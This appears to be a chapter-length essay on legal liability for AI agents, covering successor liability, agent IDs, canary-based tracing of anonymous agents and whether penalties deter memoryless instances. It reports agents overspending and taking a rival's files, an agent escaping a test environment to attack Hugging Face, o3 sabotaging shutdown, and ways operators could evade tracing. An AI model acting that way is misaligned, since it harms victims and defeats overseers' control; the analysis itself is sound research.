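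Someone who buys a company's assets normally doesn't take on its liabilities. Some courts make an exception if the sale is in effect a merger, or if the buyer is just "a new hat for the seller". If a company spins off a division, both companies can probably still be prosecuted for earlier crimes. A company stays liable when its name, owners or managers change. Improving its controls doesn't remove its liability either, although it may persuade a prosecutor to be lenient.

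So if the purchasing firm merged with a competitor a month after Monday, the new company would owe the supplier for the pumps. It could also face punishment for the price list, even if its managers had never heard of the agent. The debt is easy to justify, because the supplier's loss is the same whoever owns the firm, and firms could otherwise cancel their bills by merging. It is harder to explain why the new company deserves punishment.

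### Diamantis's alternative

Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would keep the rules on compensation but change those on punishment. In this proposal, a successor is punishable for an earlier company's crime only if it has inherited the weakness that led to it. A court would take two steps:

1. Find the feature of the original company that caused the crime or failed to prevent it, such as sales targets that encouraged fraud or missing checks on payments.
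2. Find out whether the successor still has that feature. If it does, the two companies share a "criminal identity" and the successor is liable. If no successor has it, nobody inherits the liability.

*Successor Identity* gives the example of a bank called Fells Wargo, loosely based on Wells Fargo, whose staff open many accounts that customers didn't ask for. After discovering this, the bank sells its wealth-management division, forces out its chief executive and renames itself "Fells Wargo Re-Established". Investigators then find that the cause was pressure on branch staff to open eight accounts for every customer. Changing the name doesn't reduce that pressure, and replacing one executive probably does little to reduce it, so the renamed bank is still liable. The bank that bought the wealth-management division isn't liable if the pressure never reached that division.

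In another example, a large company with excellent controls buys a small one, and neither knows that an employee of the small company has committed a crime. The large company applies its controls to the whole business. Under current law it is liable for the crime, although it couldn't have prevented it and has since fixed the problem.

This test doesn't depend on whether anyone at the renamed bank remembers the false accounts. Even replacing the whole staff might not be enough, because new employees tend to adapt to the procedures and culture they find, according to research on organisations that Diamantis reports. But if the misconduct came from one person's influence, dismissing that person could remove the cause.

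Diamantis also cites experiments on how people judge whether a group is still the same group. Participants read about a fictional school in Nazi Germany. They were more likely to say it had become a different school if it switched from teaching Nazi ideology to teaching ordinary subjects than if it only changed its administrators. This is fairly weak support for the proposal, because the participants were judging a school's identity, and someone could think a company had become a different one and still want it to pay a fine.

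The argument from incentives is better. Under current law, a company that investigates itself raises the chance that the authorities will discover a crime, and it remains liable even if it fixes the cause, so it may do better to hide what it finds. If fixing the cause ended the liability, companies would have a reason to look for problems.

One objection is that a company could commit a crime, keep the profits, reform and escape punishment. Diamantis accepts that this could happen but thinks each company could do it only once, because a truly reformed company would no longer be inclined to commit the crime. It would still owe restitution to its victims. Courts could make up for some of the lost deterrence by raising fines for companies caught before they reform.

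Diamantis also suggests that liability could come in degrees. Suppose a bank failed to report cash transactions because it trained its tellers badly, had no system for sharing information between branches and employed compliance staff who didn't take money laundering seriously. If a successor fixed two of these problems, it might inherit a third of the liability, so a fine of $900,000 would become $300,000. This would encourage partial reforms, but the one-third share depends on all three problems having contributed equally, which a court would find hard to establish.

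### Replacing the model or repairing the controls

Diamantis thinks the same idea could apply to companies that reform without any merger or sale. That would cover a firm that changes its AI agent after something goes wrong.

Suppose the €20,000 limit appeared only in the agent's written instructions, and the ordering software accepted any amount. After the trouble with the pumps, the firm could replace the model, rename the agent, and leave its instructions and permissions unchanged. Or it could keep the model and set the ordering software to reject any order above the limit.

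To find out which change removes the weakness, the firm could rerun Monday's context in a test copy of its systems, 20 times for each setup. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Setup | Runs that tried to spend over the limit | Orders over the limit that went out |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old controls | 14 | 14 |
| New model, old controls | 11 | 11 |
| Old model, repaired controls | 14 | 0 |

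Given these results, the firm that replaced the model would be in the position of Fells Wargo Re-Established. Its agent has a new name and new weights, but it can still spend €60,000 without anyone stopping it. The firm that kept the old model has removed the weakness that let the order through. Replacing the model affects the standing agent's blameworthiness on several of the philosophical views, because it broke the link with whatever made the earlier instance act as it did, but repairing the controls matters more than replacing the model for the firm's responsibility.

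But the old model tries to overspend as often as before, so the problem could return if the firm later gave it a company credit card with no enforced limit. A theft like that of the price list could also happen again if the cause was that the agent would use any file it could reach. Blocking the rival's server would prevent a repeat of that theft, while restricting the agent to an approved list of servers would prevent many others. A court that used degrees of liability could give partial credit for the narrower repair.

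Diamantis's answer to the objection about profiting once is also less convincing for AI agents. Changing a sales culture takes a company months or years, so the company can't easily reverse the change. But it can turn an agent's spending limit on before an inspection and off afterwards. So a court should ask for evidence that the repair lasted, such as a record of every change to the agent's settings.

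Under Diamantis's requirement of causal continuity, another company can be liable only if the flaw passed to it from the purchasing firm. A hospital that happens to run the same model with the same careless permissions has a problem to fix, but it isn't liable for the theft of the price list.

### Does the comparison with companies work?

Several writers have compared AI agents to companies to argue that the agents could be responsible for what they do. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued that if criminal law can accept a company as an offender, it would be unreasonable to refuse an AI system, which resembles a human more closely than a company does. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that the comparison fails, at least for moral responsibility, because companies consist of people and act only through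 them, and neither is true of AI agents.

That difference undermines many of the usual arguments about blaming companies. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that blaming a company encourages its shareholders to put checks on its managers. An AI agent has no shareholders or managers inside it who could respond to blame. A common argument against punishing companies is that the punishment hurts innocent employees and investors, but an AI agent has no such people inside it either.

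Bhargava and Velasquez also doubt that theories of corporate responsibility work even for companies. They argue that if the staff are to blame for making a company do something wrong, the company had no real choice, like someone whose brain a malicious neuroscientist has altered. If none of the staff are to blame, showing that the company had bad intentions isn't enough to hold it responsible. In their example, a Mafia boss plans to kill a man at a wedding, but the boss's toddler picks up a real gun, thinking it is a toy, and shoots the man first. The boss wanted the man dead but didn't murder him, because his intention didn't cause the death. An AI agent doesn't act through anyone else, so they think it would be easier to argue for its responsibility directly than to rely on theories about companies.

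Bhargava and Velasquez also give the example of an AI system that approves mortgages. A racist programmer builds it and later gives up those beliefs, but the system goes on discriminating. In contrast, they say, a racist organisation would change if all its members gave up their racist beliefs, because the members would start to remove the racist policies. This contrast seems overstated. The research Diamantis cites suggests that procedures can outlast the attitudes of the people who follow them, so a bank with no prejudiced staff could go on using a discriminatory lending formula until somebody examined it. The mortgage system would also change if somebody examined and repaired it.

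The purchasing agent also acts with more human involvement than they assume when they say there is no human to deter from an AI agent's act because no human took part in it. People at the firm chose the agent's permissions, decided whether it needed approval and left the limit unenforced. Holding the firm responsible gives those people a reason to choose differently next time.

Bhargava and Velasquez accept that the legal precedent still stands, because the law can treat any entity as responsible. Courts in earlier centuries tried pigs and insects. Legislators could therefore make an AI agent liable despite their objection, but it is unclear what purpose that would serve. They ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for a fatal crash, and whether we should install a virus in it.

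The best reply to the objection is to look at what makes companies' liability work in practice, rather than whether companies have minds. A company has assets that can be used to pay a debt or a fine, and officers whom a court can order to appear, explain and put things right. The law also requires it to keep certain records. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, for example, a private company must keep its accounting records for three years and a public company for six. A company can answer for a purchase that none of its staff remember largely because it has these assets, officers and records.

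An instance has none of these. If a court fined Monday's instance, it couldn't collect, because the instance has no money and would no longer exist by Thursday. According to this reply, Bhargava and Velasquez are right that an instance is a poor match for a company, but the comparison is still useful because it points to the firm, which has all three. The firm could set aside a budget for its standing agent, appoint a manager to answer for it and keep a log that the agent can't delete, but all three would still belong to the firm.

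## Would agent IDs show whom to hold responsible?

The pump supplier knows whom to sue because the order carried the purchasing firm's certificate. The rival may know only that someone at an unfamiliar network address downloaded its price list on Monday. The firm's assets, officers and records are no use to the rival until it knows which firm to pursue.

An *agent ID* is an identifier attached to an AI agent so that others can check what it is and which person or organization is behind it. Several groups have proposed these IDs, partly to solve problems like the rival's.

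### The agent nobody claimed

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a case set in 2030. A homeowner lets a Claude agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults a service built on GPT-7. A group of small open-source Qwen agents surveys nearby access points, and the household's Alexa coordinates with them all. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which is a felony.

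The homeowner can't find out who authorised this. The trail leads to an agent that approved one of the connections and identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". The Qwen agents stopped running months ago, the remaining systems all deny wrongdoing, and nobody claims the Claude agent as theirs.

The homeowner lacks what Arbel and colleagues call *thin identity*, a link from each action an AI takes to a human principal. They compare it to the checks banks make on customers so that investigators can trace money to a person. Thick identity, which distinguishes one AI actor from another, matters if the law is meant to influence the agents themselves. But thin identity still requires some way to tell agents apart, because otherwise one user could be blamed for what another user's agent did.

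Anyone who runs an agent risks being liable for what it does, so even careful users have some reason to want its actions to be hard to trace back to them. Starting another copy of a model is also much easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

A simpler, real case from early 2026 left the victim with much the same problem. An AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who works on Matplotlib, an open-source library for drawing charts, and the agent's operator first came forward anonymously. An anonymous operator can explain what happened and apologise, which is part of being answerable. But nobody can be sure they are the right person, make them answer questions, or serve court papers on them.

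The agent's memory hardly matters to this problem, because the volunteer would have needed the name of the agent's operator even if the agent had remembered every word of the attack. A verified ID could have supplied the name without making it public, as long as some organisation could contact the operator, stop the agent and give the name to a court. The ID would not have shown whether the operator had told the agent to attack anyone, because establishing that takes the agent's instructions and a transcript.

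### What should the ID attach to?

An ID can identify anything from the model to the person who owns the agent, and that choice affects what others can learn from the ID.

| ID attached to | What a valid ID shows | What remains after a memory wipe | Who can answer for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which weights were running | The weights | The developer, for flaws in the model |
| Instance | Which session acted | The ID, plus the transcript if someone kept it | Nobody, unless a record links the session to a user |
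| Deployment | Which standing agent acted, with its instructions and permissions | The agent's name and settings | Whoever runs it |
| Account | Whose login the agent used | The account records | The account holder, if the provider knows who that is |
| Owner | Which person or firm stands behind the agent | The owner | The owner |

As with signing keys, an ID that names the owner is enough for the supplier to get paid, but finding Monday's transcript requires an instance ID. A model ID helps with neither, because so many firms use the same model.

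An account ID can identify the wrong party. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, often without the directors knowing. If a buyer at the firm had used a personal subscription to run the purchasing agent, the account ID would identify the buyer, and the supplier would still have to show that the buyer was acting for the firm.

None of these ways of identifying a responsible party depends on the agent's memory. Wiping that memory prevents identification only if the agent's own notes were the sole record of which account or owner it was working for.

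### An ID for each instance

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare an instance to an individual aircraft. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, and inspectors can use it to look up that plane's repairs as well as facts about all 747s. The proposed AI ID likewise combines a unique identifier with information about the instance and the system it belongs to. It would work roughly like this:

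1. A user opens a session. The provider, meaning the company that runs the model for its users, creates an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance.
2. The provider adds or links to other information. Chan and colleagues suggest the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.
3. The provider signs the ID and binds it to the instance's output, so that nobody can alter it, forge one or attach a genuine ID to a different agent.
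4. The agent sends the ID with each request to an outside service.
5. If the agent misbehaves, the service reports the ID. The provider looks up the session and can warn the user or shut the agent down.

The links between instances matter when agents create other agents. Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent starts several others, possibly through different providers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID. Investigators can then follow the links back to the original agent and its user, even if the agents that made the calls have stopped running.

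Monday's and Thursday's instances of the purchasing agent would have different IDs. If the firm reloaded Monday's transcript, Chan and colleagues would tentatively keep Monday's ID, because the earlier history helps explain the reloaded instance's behavior. If someone regenerated a reply and continued both versions of the conversation, each branch would get a new ID linked to the original. A new instance that only reads Monday's notes is harder to classify, because their basic definition of an instance (a context window and its first user) doesn't include memory. A new ID linked to Monday's would be sensible, because it would show where the notes came from without implying that Thursday's instance had placed the order.

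Chan and colleagues don't want IDs to be compulsory everywhere. They think the best candidates for a requirement are services that let agents move large sums of money or contact people. They suggest that such services could limit how often an agent without an ID can make requests instead of blocking it. The pump supplier might accept small orders from any agent but require an ID for a €60,000 order.

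### Adding a principal and a limit

The supplier also needs to know whom the agent is acting for and what it may do. Many websites already do something similar with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account elsewhere. For example, a calendar app can use it to read a traveller's airline bookings.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. But an agent may act hours after anyone last checked on it and call several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up either letting the agent reuse the person's token or giving it a broad, permanent key. With a reused token, the pump order would look as if a manager had placed it personally.

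South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to extend OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, with separate tokens for the person, the agent and the permission:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues an ordinary token about the user.
2. The user registers the agent, and a second token describes it. This can be a bare identifier or include the agent's capabilities and limitations.
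3. The user signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks them before it lets the agent act.

If the purchasing agent had carried a delegation token with a €20,000 limit, the supplier's software could have rejected Monday's order immediately. South and colleagues argue that such tokens would reduce reliance on apparent authority, because outsiders could check what an agent's principal had actually allowed.

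Software can enforce a limit only if someone has expressed it precisely. South and colleagues don't trust a model's reading of plain-language instructions as the only safeguard. They would have a language model translate those instructions into formal rules about which files, services and tools the agent may use, and then ask the user to check the rules. But the user can miss a subtle mistranslation.

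Another proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token names the model and its version, the company that provides it, the instance, the purpose of the task and the user who delegated it. It allows the agent to read and draft email and view a calendar, and it expires after 24 hours. With a record like this, an investigator could trace a single action to both the session and the user.

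The sample covers only one step, from a user to an agent. The network-repair story involved a chain of agents, for which standards are less mature. *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a verifiable chain of delegation. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, was still at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation had a partial remedy, which exchanges the user's token for another so the agent doesn't have to impersonate the user.

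Arbel and colleagues would go further and create a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which AIs would run but identifiable people would own. The law would recognise an action as the entity's only if it carried the entity's digital certificate, and the owners would have to disclose who they were. This suits contracts, because a supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. It does less for the rival, because an agent can copy a file without permission and without showing a certificate. Every scheme in which agents present their own IDs has the same weakness.

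### Tracing an agent that shows no ID

In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but couldn't tell from the traffic whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in its test. Nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected.

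Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. The victim sees what an agent does but not which account is behind it. The provider sees the account and the text going into the model, but not what the agent does in the outside world. Their method connects the two by planting a signal, which they call a *canary*, in something the agent will read:

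1. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will find it. It could be a support message containing the code RMA-7T4Q19.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads it.
3. The investigator sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. The provider searches its logs for that window, finds the session whose input contained the code, and identifies the account. It can then warn the user, suspend the account or release the details through a legal process.

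An exact code is enough if the operator isn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in conversations and in hacking exercises. Web agents sometimes strip a page down before the model sees it, which can remove a code. When a language model did the stripping, the eight best-placed visible codes survived more than 60% of the time.

An operator who wants to hide can use software to reword everything before it reaches the model. The investigator can then plant meanings instead of exact strings. For conversations, Chocron and colleagues listed 30 writing patterns. In one setting, the investigator secretly picks five, works them into messages to the agent, and asks the provider to look for sessions that contain at least three of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose five patterns from 30. An operator who doesn't know the choice would have to suppress 28 of the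 30 to be certain of avoiding a match.

They tested this on 200,000 synthetic conversations, 10,000 real web pages and an agent attempting 15 purpose-built hacking challenges. They also compared the planted signals with large sets of unmarked material to see how often the search would pick out the wrong session. The table gives results for five planted properties. The provider had to find three of them in a conversation and four in the other settings.

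| Setting | Marked items found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the operator knows the whole list of properties and rewrites every one it finds. This nearly defeated the method in conversations, but with nine planted properties, the provider still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. Rewriting also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, which would make most scams or sales calls harder to carry out. An operator could instead discard every message it suspects is marked, but the properties are so common that in one test this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations.

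Even a false-match rate of 1.5% would pick out about 150 innocent conversations if 10,000 were running during the time window. A stricter search, requiring six of nine properties, would pick out about 20, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. The provider therefore gets a list of candidates to review, and it would be wrong to suspend someone's account just because their conversation is on it. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

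The method needs an honest provider that keeps logs and an investigator who can reach something the agent will read. It doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. But it could work well for the price list. Chocron and colleagues point out that any passage can serve as the signal if it is long enough and nobody else's session contains it at the time. If the rival put a unique code on each copy its server sent out, an investigator could send that code and the time of the download to the main providers. One of them might find the firm's account even if the agent had forgotten everything and the firm had deleted its notes.

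### Hiding the owner's name until a court asks

If every service could see who owned every agent, many people who had done nothing wrong would lose their privacy. A national system in China takes a different approach, which He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, call "split-knowledge binding". It divides what someone would need to know to name an agent's owner between two government bodies:

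1. The owner proves their identity once, including a face check, to a service that the Ministry of Public Security operates.
2. This service sends the State Information Center a reference number and confirms that the person is genuine, but withholds the name.
3. The owner registers the agent's public key with the center. The center issues a credential showing that the agent has a verified owner, without naming them.
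4. When a service asks who stands behind the agent, the agent creates a fresh proof from the credential. The service keeps the proof as a record.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the center to hand over the reference number for that agent, and then order the ministry to match the number to a name.

The ministry can identify the person but not the agent, and the center can identify only the agent. Businesses that deal with the agent know neither the person's name nor the reference number. For a company, such as the purchaser of the pumps, a check against the business register replaces the first step, because a company's identity is mostly public.

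A trace may not identify a specific instance. Agents that work under another agent can share its key, in which case the trace leads only to the group. The same happens when all of a firm's instances sign with one key.

The split protects owners from businesses, from a data breach at either body and from a curious official, but not from the state. Both bodies belong to the same government, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier stops an authority with power over both from identifying anyone it likes. The system doesn't notify people it identifies. No overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to check a whole trace, because that would require knowing both halves. He and colleagues also concede that a design requiring several parties to cooperate cryptographically would resist abuse better.

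Victims also can't learn the owner's name for themselves. Under a system like this, the Matplotlib volunteer would have had to persuade the authorities, who might not have bothered to start a trace over a hostile post.

The evidence for the system comes from people who helped build it or work for the bodies that operate it, and the lead author's company owns part of the operating venture. They wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements. They say a country shouldn't use such a system unless its courts credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing, but they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

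### Privacy and cost

Hiding the user's name protects privacy only partly. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities can identify its user, and that companies could track an ID across services as they already do with cookies. In the Chinese system, an agent's public identifier is the same everywhere, so services could pool their records. Even without a name, the records of an agent that books appointments for one household reveal a lot about that household.

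South and colleagues add that in their scheme the identity provider could see which services each agent visits. One remedy is to give each service a different identifier for the same user, but this makes it harder to notice that one agent has caused trouble on several services.

Some people could also lose access to services. Chan and colleagues worry that services would rank users by the information in their agents' IDs and unfairly turn some away. If agents with IDs dealt mainly with each other, people whose agents had none might have little choice but to get IDs too. These risks are a good reason to introduce IDs first for large payments and similar cases.

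IDs might be hard to justify if harmful incidents were rare. Users may face the tedious task of authorising an agent separately at every service, and investigators can already trace individual incidents using platform records, payment trails and court orders. In the phone-scam example, Chan and colleagues accept that police could probably trace the callers' network addresses, so IDs might only save time. Chocron and colleagues make the better case for a new system, arguing that agents could produce incidents faster than people can investigate them one by one. Thousands of stolen price lists a week might justify a national ID system even though a single theft wouldn't.

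### Borrowed, stolen and missing IDs

A valid ID can still lead to the wrong person. Its owner might lend it out or use it to buy something for another person, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager. A thief might copy it. Chan and colleagues fear that innocent users would then face false accusations without the money or expertise to show where the system had gone wrong, so they don't want investigators to treat an ID as conclusive.

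Someone could also pay a stranger to register agents, or threaten them into doing it. He and colleagues expect a black market in such registrations, since other systems that require real names have produced them. Because the face check happens only once, one recruit could register any number of agents. A successful trace would then lead to a real person who might know nothing about what the agents had done. The police would have to question that person and follow the money, as they do now when a fraudster uses someone else's bank account.

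Other agents may have no ID. Anyone can download an open-weight model and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, use or modify it without the developer's oversight. If the user runs it on their own computer, no provider issues an ID or keeps a log. Chan and colleagues suggest a service that would automatically issue IDs to such agents, modelled on the way Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. That would help honest users get their agents accepted.

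A dishonest user would not apply for an ID. Services could still refuse large orders from agents without IDs, so a supplier of pumps could protect itself fairly well. The rival is more exposed, because it never agreed to let the agent deal with its server. The gap does not cover every use of open-weight models, though. Many people rent these models from hosting companies, and the method that Chocron and colleagues tested works with those companies' logs too.

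### Throwing away a tainted ID

Suppose the firm takes the price list, then closes its purchasing agent's account and opens a new one with the same model, instructions and permissions. The new agent has a new ID and an empty list of incidents, so a supplier who checked the ID would see nothing wrong.

Discarding the ID doesn't cancel what the firm already owes, as long as the issuer keeps the old records. But it makes the ID less useful as a warning, which He et al. admit is a weakness of their system. A platform that knows only the agent can't ban its owner, who can register another agent without carrying over the first one's bad reputation.

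Links between old and new agents would help only if the owner created the new agent in a way the provider could detect. According to Chan and colleagues, a user could avoid a link by copying the old conversation into a new session by hand. The provider could catch this by comparing text across sessions, but that means reading much private material, and Chan and colleagues think such comparison may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

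Attaching the history to the owner would be more effective. In the Chinese system, the State Information Center can block all credentials tied to one reference number without learning the person's name, and services that check credentials will reject those agents at their next request. This would stop an owner from starting afresh with each new agent. It would also give a government body considerable power, because a single decision could shut down every agent a person relies on. He et al. say that only authorised agencies may request a block, but do not say which agencies those are or how an owner could appeal.

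A firm could also set up a subsidiary to own the new agent, an option most individuals don't have, and the owner's ID would then be new too. Diamantis's test for successor companies is useful here because it depends on whether the weakness that led to the wrong has survived. To apply it, a court would need to compare the two agents' instructions and permissions, so someone would have to keep the old agent's full settings, not just a hash of them.

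## Can a penalty influence an agent that does not remember the offence?

Suppose investigators trace the stolen price list to the firm's purchasing agent. A court could fine the firm, make it close the agent's account or order the developer to retrain the model. By then Monday's instance has ended, and the current one does not know about the theft. Even so, most reasons for imposing penalties don't depend on what the offender remembers.

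### What penalties are for

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) lists the purposes of punishment under US federal law: deterring crime, protecting the public from the offender, rehabilitating the offender and reflecting the seriousness of the offence. Many people would add condemning the act and repairing the harm, although civil law mostly handles repair.

A penalty deters generally if it discourages everyone who hears about it, and specifically if it discourages the person who suffered it from offending again. Specific deterrence seems to require memory, since a thief who has forgotten prison has learned nothing from it. For an agent without memory, specific deterrence becomes a case of general deterrence. The firm could add a line to its agent's instructions saying that a court fined the firm €30,000 for taking a rival's files, and Thursday's instance would learn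 as much from that line as from a report of another firm's fine.

Preventing further offences doesn't require the agent to remember earlier ones. In 2015, Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which software spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online marketplace and had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Seizing the software stopped the purchases regardless of what it had stored about them. Compensating the victim doesn't require the agent to remember either, because the money has to come from someone who has it.

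Birch and Clarke disagree about whether an offender who has forgotten an act still deserves punishment. Desert also limits punishment. Abbott and Sarch explain that most people think it unjust to punish the innocent, even if society would benefit. If Thursday's instance is a different agent from Monday's, and if an instance can be wronged at all, punishing Thursday's instance for what Monday's did would violate that limit.

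Condemnation is more complicated because it has several audiences. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that criminal law tries to persuade people that an act is wrong, and that this can't work on an AI agent that responds only to its own interests. They had in mind agents that maximise a numerical score. Their argument fits language models less well, because these can discuss moral reasons at length and developers train them on ethical principles. The rival and the public, who remember the theft, can hear a condemnation even if the agent can't.

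### Calculating whether a penalty deters

A penalty deters an agent before it acts. The agent has to know the rule, expect some chance of being caught and care about the consequences. Whether it will remember the act later matters only if its memory affects the chance of being caught.

Nerantzi and Sartor treat a sanction as a loss that an AI agent takes into account before it acts. In their example, a trading agent can earn 2 units honestly or 10 by manipulating the market. If someone detects the manipulation, the damage to the agent's reputation reduces the 10 to 8. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 on average, so the agent manipulates the market. A penalty of 100 lowers the 8 to –92 and the average to –10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

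Suppose that an agent gains 10 by taking a price list, the chance of detection is 0.5 and the penalty is 30. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than 10, so it deters an agent that cares about the whole penalty. But if only half of the penalty affects things that the deciding instance cares about, that instance's expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the gain, so the penalty does not deter it.

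In general, a penalty deters an instance if the chance of detection, times the penalty, times the share of it that the instance cares about, is greater than the gain from the offence. In the table, the gain is always 10 and the chance of detection is always 0.5.

| Share of the penalty the instance cares about | Expected cost of a penalty of 30 | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | More than 20 |
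| Two thirds | 10 | More than 30 |
| Half | 7.5 | More than 40 |
| A tenth | 1.5 | More than 200 |
| None | 0 | No penalty is enough |

A court could compensate for a low share by imposing a larger penalty, but the firm would pay all of it. At a share of one tenth, the firm would lose more than 200 over a theft worth 10. Nerantzi and Sartor also warn against extreme penalties because courts sometimes blame the wrong party, and because breaking a rule is occasionally justified, as in an emergency.

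Forgetting can weaken deterrence by making detection less likely. If the agent's notes are the main evidence and the agent can delete them, the chance of detection might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. For a penalty of 30, the expected penalty would then fall from 15 to 6, even for an instance that gave the penalty full weight.

### What might a short-lived instance care about?

People deciding whether to steal know that they may go to prison themselves, so they usually give the penalty close to its full weight. An AI instance that commits an offence on Monday will be gone before any court hears the case. How much weight it gives to a later penalty depends on what it is trying to achieve, and this is the main unknown in trying to deter it.

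Nerantzi and Sartor avoid the problem by assuming that the agent's score reflects only its user's interests. A fine on the firm then counts in full, even for an instance with ten minutes left to run. A person can likewise care about what happens to their family after they die. So a short run time doesn't by itself reduce how much the penalty counts for the agent.

But nobody specifies a score like this for an agent built on a language model. Arbel and colleagues describe its goals as a mixture of what it generalised from its training, its standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it finds as it works. Monday's instance might care about the firm's finances over the coming years, or only about finishing the day's purchasing. In the second case, a fine next year would not affect its decision.

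There is a little evidence on whether models care about what happens to their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. If so, an instance might care about a penalty that falls on a later instance.

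This is weak evidence for setting a penalty, because the warning about the only copy also made the situation more dramatic, and the models may have reacted to that. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, warns that models' behaviour depends heavily on context and that artificial-sounding dilemmas may reveal little about them. The essay is named after a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system, which can be counted as one organism or as thousands. It argues that the individual AI can likewise be a conversation, a model or a whole family of models. A penalty aimed at the wrong one may not matter to the instance making the decision.

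Milder sanctions raise the same problem. Blycha and colleagues propose that when an agent breaks a rule, the agents dealing with it should restrict what it may do, in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing once it has put things right. They also suggest that agents could express disapproval, as members of a hunting band do. They say it is unknown whether disapproval changes an agent's later conduct, and that its effect may differ for a subagent that another agent creates for a single task. A restriction on the agent's account would still bind later instances, but disapproval that only Monday's instance received would be lost when its session ended.

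### Thick identity and the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues want the law to give AI agents something lasting to lose. They argue that thin identity, which links an AI's action to a human, isn't enough. The human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful human can't check every decision without losing the benefit of using an agent. They argue that if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, nobody would want a legal system that could hold only Walmart liable.

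They therefore also want *thick identity*, a boundary between AI actors that each have stable goals. They illustrate the need for it with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law has to treat the twins as separate in the first case and as a unit in the second. Monday's and Thursday's instances could resemble either pair.

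Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, an AI-run company with human owners. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. One or more AIs would hold a master key to its assets and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. The assets would remain after an instance ended, so a court could still take them years later.

The argument that this would produce thick identity starts from what Arbel and colleagues call the *resource constraint thesis*. Whatever an AI agent's goals are, it needs resources to achieve them, above all computing power. If those resources belong to an A-corp, a fine reduces what its AIs can achieve. Two mechanisms would then give the A-corp as a whole a stable set of goals:

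1. **Incentives.** An AI that holds the master key risks losing everything if it shares control with an AI that has other goals. Suppose one instance of Claude wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the other compare taxi prices but not buy the ticket. It would give broad powers only to AIs that it was confident shared its goals.
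2. **Selection.** Some key-holders will choose badly. Their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects or lose it in lawsuits, and eventually they won't be able to pay for computing power. The A-corps that survive will tend to be those whose AIs work towards compatible goals.

Arbel and colleagues compare this to how human companies choose managers and go bankrupt. They want A-corp membership to be compulsory, at least for high-risk work, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check the AI's credentials.

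### Does needing resources produce stable goals?

The first step is sound for agents with long-term goals. An agent that wants to run a warehouse for ten years has a reason to avoid a fine in year two. But Monday's instance needs computing power only until it finishes Monday's purchasing. It can't spend the A-corp's money after that, so the resource argument gives it a reason to care about next year's balance only if its goals already extend beyond its session.

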